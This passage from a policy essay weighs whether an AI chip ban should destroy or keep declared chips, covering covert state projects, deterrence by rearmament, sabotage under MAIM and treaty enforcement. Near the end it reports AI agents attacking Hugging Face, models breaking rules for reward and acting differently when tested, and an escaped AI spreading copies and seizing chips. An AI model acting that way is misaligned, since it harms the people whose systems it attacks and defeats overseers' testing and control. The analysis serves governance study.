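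Most of the delay comes from a shortage of chips for experiments. Researchers test ideas by training many models, and some ideas can only be shown to work at large scale. In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and devotes roughly half of them to AI research. If research were proportional to computing power, the secret project would take 200 years to do what everyone else did in one. The project has about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal.

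Even so, ten years can seem too long. The deal takes full effect in 2030, the year in which the AI Futures Project thinks superintelligence would otherwise have arrived, so the cheat might seem to have only about a year's work left. With a thirtieth of the computing power, that work would take 30 years if progress is proportional to computing power, but only five and a half if progress is proportional to its square root. It would take ten years if the thirtyfold cut in computing power slowed progress tenfold. This is a rough check and not the group's own model, but it shows how much the answer depends on a relationship that researchers still dispute.

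A secret project also needs staff, and a government could hardly move hundreds of the best researchers into hiding without colleagues or foreign intelligence services noticing. *How to Catch a GPU* recommends whistleblower programmes for finding concealed data centres, and a larger staff includes more potential whistleblowers. AI models could do some of the work instead. The AI Futures Project assumes that monitoring would make it very hard for a cheat to use the strongest lawful models for its research undetected. If the cheat had copied a strong model's weights before the ban, it could run the model itself, but this would leave fewer chips for its experiments.

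The estimate also assumes that the cheat can copy only a limited amount from others. Although Plan A would make all AI research public, it would also hold back algorithmic progress and get most improvements by adding chips, which cannot be copied as ideas can. Someone discussing the AI Futures Project's announcement guessed that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing, but gave no calculation.

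A ban that destroyed the chips would change the result in two opposing ways. With no lawful large-scale research, a secret project would have less to copy and would probably advance more slowly, but it would also need to achieve less. Under Plan A, lawful AI reaches the level of top human experts in the 2030s, so a secret project has to catch up with that before it has any advantage. After destruction, it would only have to beat whatever models other states could still run on ordinary computers. The decade is therefore a poor guide to how soon a hidden stock would help a state that wanted to dominate others.

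In its scenario, the AI Futures Project puts a covert project's chance of success below 10 per cent, because the project would have to stay hidden and still advance fast enough. It concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile, but that also depends on the stakes. With a 10 per cent chance of success, a government weighing the gain from winning against the loss from failing would cheat if the gain were more than nine times the loss. Destroying the declared chips increases the gain for a government that wants dominance. One reader also objected that slowing the United States could be a goal in itself, in which case China would benefit from signing and cheating even if its secret project failed.

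The same group thinks the deal itself is much more likely to fail, with about an even chance that it dissolves or seriously degrades by 2040. Astral Codex Ten also ranks the deal's collapse above the hidden 1.5 per cent among the risks of moving too slowly. After a collapse, any state that had kept its declared chips could immediately use them for work the deal had banned. On these estimates, destroying the chips would guard against the more likely failure, but it would also give a successful cheat a near monopoly on AI chips.

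### How better algorithms shorten the wait

If efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, smaller and smaller clusters become dangerous. The table applies that rate to the cluster sizes in MIRI's commentary. The last column shows how many years it would take until each cluster could match the Grok 4 run in 100 days of computing.

| H100-equivalents | Can inspectors find it? | Time for the Grok 4 run with today's algorithms | Wait until 100 days is enough |
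|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | 58 days | None |
| 10,000 | Probably | 1.6 years | 1.6 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 16 years | 3.7 years |
| 100 | Hard below this size | 160 years | 5.8 years |

In under four years, a cluster that inspectors might well miss could do work that now takes tens of thousands of chips. Astral Codex Ten concludes that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, no agreement between states that distrust each other can work, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

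Such gains would also make the decade estimate too long. With today's algorithms, the state with 300,000 chips would need 53 years for a run a thousand times the size of Grok 4's, so it would do better to wait for improvements before starting. If efficiency triples each year, it would finish soonest by waiting 3.7 years and then training for 11 months, a total of 4.6 years. If efficiency grows by only 50% a year, the shortest total is ten years, with seven and a half spent waiting and two and a half training. If efficiency grows by a factor of a each year and the run would last T years today, the shortest total is (1 + ln(T ln a)) / ln a years, as long as T ln a is greater than 1.

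A real project would spend the waiting time on experiments, and nobody knows whether a thousand times Grok 4 is the right amount. But the comparison shows that a decade's delay requires algorithmic progress to slow a great deal. A ban would probably slow it. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* credits algorithms with about half of AI scaling since 2020, but researchers made those advances while their supply of chips was growing quickly. Destroying the declared chips would leave most researchers without the means to test new ideas, and the MIRI draft would also restrict the research by law. Chips also wear out, so a cheat running a ten-year project would need spares or a secret factory.

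An algorithmic breakthrough could still make all these figures wrong. One participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement considered what would happen if Washington and Beijing both learned of an extremely efficient algorithm for superintelligence. Each could then run it in secret, almost regardless of how many declared chips the two sides had destroyed. The agreement would hold only if both governments were so afraid of losing control that each refused to use the algorithm even though the other might.

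### The hidden chemical weapons of Libya and Syria

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, member states destroyed the weapons they had declared, but some also kept hidden ones. The United States was the last to finish destroying its declared weapons, in July 2023. By then, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents declared by eight countries.

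Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004 and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent. After rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new authorities reported another stockpile that included several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard. Gaddafi's government had kept it secret for seven years while inspectors were visiting the country.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and shipped them out by mid-2014. Inspectors soon found gaps in the declaration, which Syria then amended many times. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) held the Syrian government responsible. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in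 December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might be connected with his weapons programme.

Inspectors in Libya and Syria correctly certified the destruction of what each government had declared. Libya's secret store was discovered because the government fell. In Syria, evidence of undeclared weapons came from samples, inconsistent paperwork and the use of the weapons. The convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection at short notice, but no member did so in its first 25 years. The MIRI draft also relies on challenge inspections, and its members might be just as reluctant to demand them.

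Even so, the United States lost little by destroying its own stockpile while Libya and Syria cheated. A state that secretly held the world's last mustard shells would have a relative capacity of 100 per cent, but it still could not coerce a country with gas masks, an air force and nuclear weapons. A hidden store of sarin also does not help its owner invent something better, whereas hidden chips can train models that help design their successors. If superintelligence would let one state overpower all the others, the chemical weapons case makes destroying chips look safer than it would be.

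Hidden AI chips and hidden chemical shells also differ in how hard they are to find. A shell can lie in a bunker for years without electricity or staff, while 300,000 working chips need hundreds of megawatts and a team of engineers. Nearly all AI chips come from a few manufacturers that keep sales records, whereas many ordinary chemical plants handle the ingredients of mustard agent. But a chip in storage is as inconspicuous as a shell, and it leaves no chemical traces for inspectors to collect. A state could keep its hidden chips switched off until it had the algorithms it wanted, and would then need to run them undetected only during training.

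## Whether kept chips would deter a cheater

A state with hidden chips might leave them switched off if it expected its rivals to restart their own in response. This is one reason to keep the declared chips. Members of a ban could warn that if anyone starts building a superintelligence, they will resume their own work to keep up. The idea comes from plans to abolish nuclear weapons, which also had to deal with the danger that one state would cheat.

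### Deterrence by the ability to rearm

An early form of the idea appeared in 1946 in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American plan to put the world's nuclear plants under an international authority. The authority could not have defended a plant against the host country's army, so the report proposed spreading the plants among the leading powers. If one government seized the plants on its soil, the others could seize theirs and be at no disadvantage. AI chips are poorly distributed by that standard, since the United States has about seven times as many as China.

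Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, traces the idea through the Cold War. The strategist Herman Kahn wanted the United States to keep factories that could quickly increase arms production, because a state that can react fast has less to fear from a partner's cheating. In his 1962 *Foreign Affairs* article "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament", Schelling argued that disarmed states would still know how to rearm, so peace would depend on whether a head start in rearming was decisive.

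Jonathan Schell, a writer who campaigned for disarmament, made the fullest case for this kind of deterrence in *The Abolition* (1984). He proposed that states give up their nuclear weapons but stay in an agreed state of readiness to make more. "Factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint," he wrote, because if one state built an arsenal, the threatened states would do the same. The old balance of terror would then return, so no state would gain by rearming first.

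Mazarr (1995), in *Virtual nuclear arsenals*, discussed a milder version, which a 1997 book he edited describes in detail. States would take their weapons apart, for example by removing the warheads from missiles, and keep the components. They could then threaten to reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. Sealed AI chips are more like Mazarr's stored components than Schell's blueprints, because a government could restart the chips about as quickly as it could reassemble those weapons.

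Schelling later became one of the idea's sharpest critics. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), he warned that in a disarmed world, a dozen countries would have hair-trigger plans to rebuild their weapons and target lists for attacking each other's nuclear facilities. In a crisis, the first to finish a few bombs could use them, or threaten to use them, to stop everyone else. Charles Glaser, a political scientist, had also argued in 1998 that races to rearm would be unstable. Bollfrass replied in *Freezer Burn, Part II* (2009) that Schelling overrates what a handful of weapons would do for the first state to rearm. *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2016) examines the conditions under which states would have little reason to rearm out of fear that a rival might.

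For AI chips, the argument that a threat to resume would deter cheating needs five premises:

1. The other members discover the cheating in time.
2. Their kept chips let them catch up.
3. Once they have discovered it, resuming is better for them than holding back.
4. The cheat believes they would resume.
5. Being ready to resume does not itself start a race.

### Discovery and catching up

Whether members discover a cheater in time depends on how long they would need to catch up. Suppose a secret project has 300,000 chips and needs ten years to build a superintelligence, which is close to the AI Futures Project's estimate for a hidden stock. At the end of 2025 the United States had roughly 14 million chips, 48 times as many. If research speeds up in proportion to computing power, an American effort starting from the same point would take two and a half months. If it speeds up only with the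 square root of computing power, the effort would take 17 months. In that slower case, the United States could discover the project eight and a half years after it began and still finish at about the same time, but if it discovered the project with only a year to go, it would finish five months late.

China would have much less time to discover a secret American project. Its companies held about a million chips at the end of 2025, a little over three times the secret project's stock. On the square-root assumption, they would need five and a half years to finish a matching project, so Beijing would have to discover the American one before it was halfway through. A threat to match would therefore restrain China more than it would restrain the United States.

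A government that cheats has to plan without knowing when others will find out. If the chance of discovery is 15 per cent a year, a Chinese project has a 25 per cent chance of staying hidden for the eight and a half years it needs. An American project needs only four and a half years and has a 48 per cent chance. These odds would worry a cautious government, but a bolder one might accept them.

The calculation assumes that the threatener could restart at full strength after years of inactivity. Ford's list of the problems with staying ready to rebuild nuclear weapons includes relearning lost skills, keeping experts, and preventing the whole programme from decaying. Staying ready would be even harder under a ban on AI, because the MIRI draft forbids the research that lawful experts would need to stay in practice, while the cheater's staff would keep learning. The kept chips would also fall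 behind any newer ones the cheater had made or bought.

Intelligence gathered about a cheater's project might show the threatener which methods work and save it years of experiments. Under an agreement like Plan A, lawful AI also keeps improving, so the threatener would start from a higher level, and its threat to catch up would be more plausible than under a complete halt.

### Whether resuming would be worth it

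A state can restore a balance by matching a rival's nuclear arsenal because states can control their bombs, but they may not be able to control a superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out that a rival's superintelligence endangers other states whether or not the rival controls it, and they propose sabotaging such projects. Building a second superintelligence might protect a state from one that a rival controls, but it offers little protection from one that nobody controls, and the second might escape control too.

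Let a be the chance that a superintelligence obeys its builder, and s the chance that the cheat will succeed in building one if others hold back. The threatener's choice can be put in rough numbers:

- The ban holds, or the threatener has an obedient superintelligence and no disobedient one exists: 100.
- Only the cheat has a superintelligence, and it obeys: 20.
- Anyone has a superintelligence that does not obey: 0.

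Suppose that the threatener would certainly succeed if it resumed, that resuming would not change the cheat's chances, and that whether one superintelligence obeys has no bearing on whether the other does. The expected values are then:

holding back = 100(1 − s) + 20sa

resuming = 100(1 − s)a + 100sa²

The table gives both values for low, middle and high a, first for a cheat that is certain to succeed (s = 1) and then for one with an even chance (s = 0.5).

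| a | Hold back, s = 1 | Resume, s = 1 | Hold back, s = 0.5 | Resume, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 51 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 25 | 55 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 81 | 59 | 85.5 |

When a is 0.1, resuming is a mistake in both cases. If the cheater is certain to succeed, the chance of a good outcome is already small, and a second project makes it smaller. If the cheater might fail, resuming is a much worse mistake, because it gives up an even chance that nobody builds a superintelligence. A cheater that knew the threatener believed this would expect it not to resume.

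Resuming is the threatener's better choice if a is above 0.2 when the cheat is certain to succeed, above 0.68 when it has an even chance, and above 0.93 when its chance is one in ten. When a is 0.5, the threatener should therefore resume against a cheat that is certain to succeed, but not against one with an even chance or less. A government that accepted the AI Futures Project's figure of under 10 per cent for a covert project's chance of success would have little reason to carry out the threat unless it was almost sure of controlling the result. The threat becomes more believable as the cheat gets closer to success, but the threatener then has less time to catch up.

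When a is 0.9, the threat is credible against both cheats, but the ban is worth less. If both sides raced instead, each would score 100a² in this model, or 81, so the ban is worth 19 points more than the race, compared with 99 more when a is 0.1. Someone who expects two obedient superintelligences to bring great wealth and new medicines might score that outcome at 130 instead of 100. The race would then be worth about 105, more than the ban's 100, so the ban would be a mistake.

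Many prominent estimates of the danger are towards the optimistic end of this range. Scher and colleagues quote the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who in 2023 put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has said 10 to 25 per cent. If all of that risk came from disobedience, *a* would be between 0.75 and 0.9. A government that shared these views could credibly threaten to match a cheater that was likely to succeed. But the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction, which would mean that *a* is near zero. A government that joined the ban for this reason would have the least credible threat.

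The model may make resuming look worse than it is by assuming that the two superintelligences obey or disobey independently. If both projects used the same methods, their systems might well both obey or both disobey. A second project would then add no danger if the cheat was certain to succeed, and resuming would score 100a against 20a for holding back, which is better at any a above zero. But if the cheat has only an even chance of succeeding, resuming is still better only when a is above 0.56, because the cheat might fail and the threatener might then build the world's only superintelligence and lose control of it.

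People may also resume even when the calculation weighs against it. Elon Musk called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation in 2017 and later founded xAI. Scher and colleagues note that he has indicated he joined the race because he believes it would happen without him. States could reason in the same way. The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns in a post that states with their own hardware may abandon the agreement and join the race if they are not certain they can stop an illegal project. The team treats this as a danger to the agreement, but it would also discourage a cheater that expected it. This is probably the best argument that the threat is credible, but it relies on governments doing something that most supporters of a ban would regard as a disaster.

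A smaller threat might be easier to believe. In his 1960 book, Schelling argued that a state can threaten to risk disaster when it could not credibly threaten certain disaster. Members could announce that they would train models as strong as the cheat's latest and stop when the cheat stopped. If each round carried a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, a government might be willing to begin, and after ten rounds the total risk would be 18 per cent. This could put pressure on a cheat still years from its goal, if each side could see what the other was doing, but it would do little against one about to finish.

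### The cheat's estimate

One reply to the credibility problem is that deterrence depends on what the cheater believes, so the cheater's estimate of *a* matters more than the threatener's. The cheater's estimate is probably higher, because a government that expects to lose control has little reason to cheat.

Suppose a cheater values the ban at 100, owning the only superintelligence at 200 if it is obedient, sharing the world with another obedient one at 100, and any outcome with a disobedient one at 0. Let c be the cheater's estimate of the chance that a given superintelligence would be obedient. If nobody responds, cheating is worth 200c, which is better than the ban when c is above 0.5. If others are certain to build their own, cheating is worth 100c², because both superintelligences must be obedient, and this never exceeds the value of the ban. The certainty of a response would therefore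 deter even a confident cheater.

But the response is not certain. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance that others discover the project in time and match it is above (2c − 1)/(2c − c²). That threshold is 24 per cent for a cheater with c at 0.6 and 81 per cent for one with c at 0.9. In the earlier example, the United States had a 75 per cent chance of discovering a Chinese project in time. That would not deter the more confident cheater even if the United States were certain to respond. The less confident cheater would be deterred if it thought the United States would respond about one time in three.

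The cheater's confidence makes the threat less effective, since the cheater expects more from success. It may also make the threat more believable, if the cheater assumes that rival leaders privately share its confidence and that their warnings about extinction are a bargaining position. Those leaders would have spent years telling their voters that nobody can control a superintelligence. If the cheater believed them, it would expect them not to carry out the threat. They could hardly announce that they had changed their minds without undermining support for the ban.

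A country that threatened to restart its kept chips could at least show easily that it had them. Schelling suggests that asking whether a country has the bomb really means asking how many weapons it could produce and by what date. Inspectors from the cheater's own country could count the chips, check that they worked and estimate how fast they could restart. The cheater would then doubt only the other country's willingness to use them.

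Some cheaters might not mind if others matched them. Hudson Institute's *Nuclear deterrence with unusable weapons* objects that much of the writing on deterrence by rearmament assumes that nuclear weapons serve only to deter other nuclear weapons. A state that wanted a bomb to make up for a weak army would still want one if its rivals rearmed. Similarly, a government that wanted a superintelligence mainly for economic growth would lose little if a rival had one too. If it scored that outcome at 130 and put c at 0.9, cheating would be worth 105 even if others were certain to respond, so the threat to resume would not deter it.

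### How readiness could start a race

Even a threat that deterred every deliberate cheat could cause a race by accident. The standard example is the summer of 1914, when the European powers called up their reserves and moved them to the frontiers by rail. In a passage from *Arms and Influence*, reprinted in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026), Schelling writes that mobilisation was hard and dangerous to stop once it had begun. He adds that a country took the same steps to prepare for war as to start one, so its neighbours could not tell caution from attack.

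A ban with two large kept stocks could produce a similar crisis. Suppose that the United States and China have both sealed their chips. Each scores the outcomes as follows:

| What the two states do | Value to the state |
|---|---|
| Neither restarts | 100 |
| It restarts and the other does not | 70 |
| Both restart | 40 |
| The other restarts and it does not | 20 |

Neither state wants a race, but the worst outcome for each is to wait while the other restarts. If p is the chance that the other restarts, waiting is worth 100 − 80p and restarting is worth 70 − 30p. A state should therefore wait unless it thinks p is above 60 per cent.

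Now a faulty power sensor at a Chinese data centre indicates that the chips are running. Before the alarm, Washington put the chance of a Chinese restart that month at 1 per cent. The sensor detects 90 per cent of real restarts but also gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of months with no restart. After the alarm, the chance of a real restart is 0.009/(0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15 per cent. Washington decides to wait, but as a precaution it recalls its engineers and reconnects some of the network cables, so that it could restart its own chips within a day instead of a week.

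Chinese inspectors at the American sites report these preparations. Beijing knows that its own chips are off, and it may suspect that Washington has invented the alarm as an excuse. It also began with a 1 per cent estimate that the other government was planning to restart. A government planning to restart would certainly make such preparations, while one with no such plan would make them in perhaps one month in a hundred. Beijing's estimate therefore rises to about 50 per cent, which is still below the 60 per cent threshold, so it waits too. Because both governments wait, they have time to find the broken sensor.

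The outcome changes if restarting alone is worth 90 instead of 70, because a state should then restart once it thinks p is above a third. Washington still waits after the alarm, but Beijing sees the American preparations and restarts. American sensors then detect a real restart. The faulty instrument and Washington's reasonable precaution have started a race that neither side wanted.

Unequal chip stocks would increase the danger. A state that expects to rebuild more slowly than its rival has a reason to start earlier in a crisis, as the Hudson Institute observes about nuclear weapons. China, with a fraction of America's chips, would rebuild more slowly and so might restart on weaker evidence of cheating. Either side might also attack or sabotage the other's data centres, whose addresses the ban's register would list.

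The danger of a false alarm depends largely on how valuable a head start would be, and Bollfrass's objection to Schelling has some force here. If building a superintelligence takes 17 months after a restart, a week's lead is little more than 1 per cent of that time, and a government could check its instruments before restarting without losing much. If the work takes only two months, a week's lead matters far more, particularly if each new model speeds up work on the next. A ban that keeps everyone far from superintelligence would make false alarms less dangerous. An agreement like Plan A would leave less work to do after a restart, which would help members catch up with a cheat but also give them more reason to hurry in a crisis.

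The parties could agree in advance on how to respond to an alarm. Schelling suggests that states facing a race to rearm might propose a crash "rearmament agreement", under which all sides build small arsenals while inspectors watch. For AI, the parties could similarly restart chips on a fixed schedule, with each side's inspectors at the other's sites. As with destroying chips in stages, they would have to agree beforehand whether to match the number of chips or the percentage.

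They could also make every restart slow, for example by storing the networking equipment abroad. A six-month delay would leave plenty of time to discover that an alarm was false, but it would also lengthen the American effort in the earlier example from 17 months to 23. Washington would then have to discover the secret project nearly two years before it finished. The cheater would not face this delay, because its hidden chips would never have been under seal.

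## What compute adds to a response after cheating is found

Governments that discover a secret project can restart the kept chips to match the cheater, but they can also try to stop the project, and most ways of doing that need no AI chips. Scher and colleagues list precedents from disputes over weapons of mass destruction. American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in 1998 after it failed to cooperate with weapons inspectors. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test. In 2010 Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that the United States and Israel reportedly developed together, destroyed many of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium.

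### What each response needs

Suppose a whistleblower reveals a forbidden project with 300,000 chips at 60 sites. The table gives rough estimates of how many AI chips the other members would need for each response.

| Response | What it could achieve | AI chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | An explanation, inspections, perhaps a halt | None |
| Sanctions | A higher price for continuing | None |
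| Supply cut-offs | No replacement chips or parts | None |
| Sabotage | Delay without open war | Few or none in past cases, perhaps more against a project that AI defends |
| Physical attack | Loss of the chips or their power supply | None beyond what armed forces already use |
| Intelligence analysis | The location of other sites and an estimate of the project's progress | Thousands for a worldwide search |
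| Cyber defence | Protection from attacks by the project's AI | About 10,000 to repair software, perhaps hundreds of thousands in a running fight |
| Medical and biological defence | Early warning of outbreaks, new vaccines and drugs | Few, because trials and factories set the pace |

Cutting off supplies works slowly against a state that already has its chips. If the chips last five years, the state loses about a fifth of them each year. Sanctions can also take years, but members that kept their own chips would have one more sanction available. The MIRI Technical Governance Team wants to attract states into the agreement by giving them access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work. Members could withdraw that access from a state that cheated.

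The larger numbers in the table are based on running a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time, which takes about 2×10^11 operations for each token (a word or part of one). An H100 performing 10^15 useful operations a second could process 5,000 tokens a second in theory and perhaps 1,000 in practice. Analysts who wanted the model to process a new satellite image of every square kilometre of land each day would need about 1,700 chips if each image took 1,000 tokens. Simpler image software would need fewer.

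Suppose members want to check a billion lines of important software for cyber defence, at ten tokens a line. One chip could read it in about four months. Finding the flaws, writing repairs and testing them might take a thousand times as much computation, which would occupy 10,000 chips for 12 days. During an ongoing attack, though, the number of chips the defenders need depends on how many the attacker has. If the cheat used all 300,000 chips to attack foreign networks, it could run 30 times as many copies of a model as a defender with 10,000.

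Biological defence depends much less on computing. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised it 11 months later, after trials. More chips would have shortened the design work by at most two days.

### How the MIRI agreement would enforce the ban

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a member that suspects another of cheating first asks for an explanation. The suspected state has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the answer does not resolve the suspicion, the Executive Council can call a challenge inspection. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions".

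A project spread across many sites could outlast this procedure. The draft allows 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so inspectors would need three years to visit 60 sites unless the council raised the limit.

The Protective Actions in Article XII include cyber operations to sabotage a project, seizure of chip clusters, and military action to disable or destroy AI hardware. Except in emergencies, members should first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A member may act when it has credible evidence that someone is building a superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. It must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, including that the other side has verifiably surrendered or destroyed its chips.

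A member can act without the Executive Council's permission. This matters if the cheat is the United States or China, because either could veto a challenge inspection on its own soil. The council reviews each action afterwards, but the same veto could protect a great power that used Article XII as a pretext. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, has almost the same article but gives the review to a council of 15 states that decides most matters by majority, so a great power could be outvoted.

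Both drafts also include a request that members not retaliate against a justified Protective Action. A government under attack might well ignore it, particularly if it had nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave the threat of such action unstated. They state it explicitly because they regard deterrence as central and it has to work even on a government that wrongly expects to benefit from a superintelligence.

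The register of declared chips would make Article XII easier to carry out against a member that kept breaking the agreement, because whoever came to remove or destroy the chips would know the few sites where they were kept. The treaty draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies lets the treaty's agency order a state to move its chips into fewer sites, and suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours of leaving an international airport.

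Declared chips still matter once a hidden project is discovered, even though the list of them does not help anyone find hidden chips. The government running the project no longer has to keep it secret, so it can use its declared chips on it too. On the figures for the end of 2025, a Chinese project could grow from 300,000 chips to about 1.3 million, and an American one to more than 14 million. To prevent this, the other members would have to seize or disable the declared chips within days. If the ban had destroyed those chips at the start, the cheating government would have only its hidden ones.

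### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage could restrain states even without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one. Under MAIM, states would have little reason to try to dominate the world through AI, because each would expect its rivals to disrupt the project. The rivals would begin with covert sabotage, move to open cyberattacks if that failed, and attack physically only as a last resort. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that physical targets could include energy supplies as well as data centres.

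The authors deny that they are recommending attacks. They say that states already have the means and the motive to sabotage each other's AI projects, and that governments should make this situation stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, notes that mutual deterrence has the attraction of slowing both sides, whereas in a race each side tries to slow its rival and speed itself up.

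MAIM also avoids the main weakness of a threat to resume building. A government that thinks nobody can control a superintelligence could still carry out a threat of sabotage, because successful sabotage leaves nobody with one. Sabotage needs few chips, so the more credible the threat is, the less reason there is to keep a large stock for deterrence.

Critics doubt that a threat of sabotage is credible. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford argues that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while progress in AI has no such moment. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a threat of sabotage requires red lines that everyone knows about and others can monitor, the ability to disrupt a project, and the will to do it.

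A ban's limits on training runs and undeclared clusters would serve as red lines. However, dozens of existing models exceed the MIRI draft's training limit, and a president might be unwilling to bomb a data centre for training one more. A red line that states would certainly enforce would have to be closer to the danger, where a mistake about timing would do more harm.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) also addresses timing. It identifies the key assumption that there is a level of progress that others can detect and interrupt, and that interrupting it would prevent AI from becoming smarter than humans. A secret project on hidden chips might pass that level before anyone noticed.

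Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that states would be willing to act. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. Rendall et al. find it hard to imagine either power going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless research. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a similar gamble is most likely if a rival's AI is visibly improving itself very quickly.

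A government might wait to attack a secret project because the attack could start a nuclear war. Suppose it puts that risk at 5 per cent and considers nuclear war as bad as losing control of a superintelligence. If the project has a 10 per cent chance of success, and a superintelligence would have an even chance of escaping control, the project carries a 5 per cent risk of loss of control. Even an attack certain to work would then gain nothing. If the project's chance of success rises to 80 per cent, its risk rises to 40 per cent and the same attack looks worthwhile, so a government that reasons this way will act late.

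Better security could make MAIM more dangerous. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that projects must be secure enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but open enough for rival states to watch and disrupt them. If AI helps developers keep out rival states too, covert sabotage and cyberattacks may stop working. *Against racing to AGI* warns that states could then threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Future sabotage may also need more computing power than Stuxnet did, since a cheat with 300,000 chips could use some of them to guard its networks.

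In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to critics of MAIM by repeating that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage, and that states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone designed a system for it. This is a fair answer to those who consider MAIM too aggressive, because refusing to plan for such threats does not remove them. It is a less convincing answer to doubts about detection, because a state still has to find a hidden project before it can stop it.

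### Using existing models for defence

The best reason to keep chips for a crisis is that the other members will have to protect themselves if sabotage and force fail or come too late. Scher and colleagues do not think defence can replace a ban, because some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker. Even where defenders might eventually win, for example by repairing all critical software, AI may be able to attack before they finish. A stock of working chips could shorten the time defenders need if members used it before the cheat's system was ready.

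A simple calculation suggests that defensive AI of a fixed quality helps a lot against a moderately capable attacker, but less and less as the attacker improves. Suppose a country depends on 1,000 computer systems, and an attack on each has a one in a thousand chance of success. The chance that all 1,000 hold is 37 per cent. If defensive AI cuts each system's risk to a tenth, that chance rises to 90 per cent. Against an attacker that succeeds one time in a hundred, the same improvement raises the chance from almost zero to 37 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because a country can survive the loss of some systems and one flaw can affect many of them.

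The events of 2026 are stronger evidence that AI can attack than that it can defend. The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI had excellent models and more than a million chips' worth of computing power, but computing power is of limited use to a defender who is not watching the right place.

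The models might also be unreliable defenders. Rendall and colleagues cite OpenAI's report and incident reports from the evaluation group METR and the UK's AI Security Institute as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules when this helps them obtain a reward. They also cite OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra as evidence that leading models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result. Officials who certified a model to defend a power grid therefore could not be sure that it would behave the same way in use. They would have to monitor the model as well, which takes more staff and chips.

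### Facing a far more capable system

Existing models would probably help least against the greatest danger, a hostile superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues compare people trying to control one to small children trying to control an adult. Models at today's level might do little better, however many copies the defenders ran. Scher and colleagues expect a superintelligence to be able to invent entirely new kinds of technology, and defenders can't prepare for a weapon that nobody has thought of.

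Defenders have some reason for hope because they control the buildings and the power, and can disconnect a network that they cannot protect. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. But these protections are mostly physical precautions that states could take without AI chips, so they do little to justify keeping a large stock.

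An AI outside its makers' control would also make most of the responses in the table useless. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that sanctions, legal liability and even force may have little effect on an AI that can copy itself and obtain its own computing power. Threats work on an adversary that wants to avoid punishment, and such an AI may not respond to them.

Kept chips could even help an escaped system. Rendall and colleagues expect such a system to spread copies of itself over the internet. If members had destroyed their declared chips, it would find mostly ordinary computers and clusters of up to 16 chips, but if they had kept tens of millions of chips running, it could try to take those over too. Chips that are switched off and disconnected are much safer from takeover, but they cannot be used for defense until someone restarts them.

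### Early and late discovery

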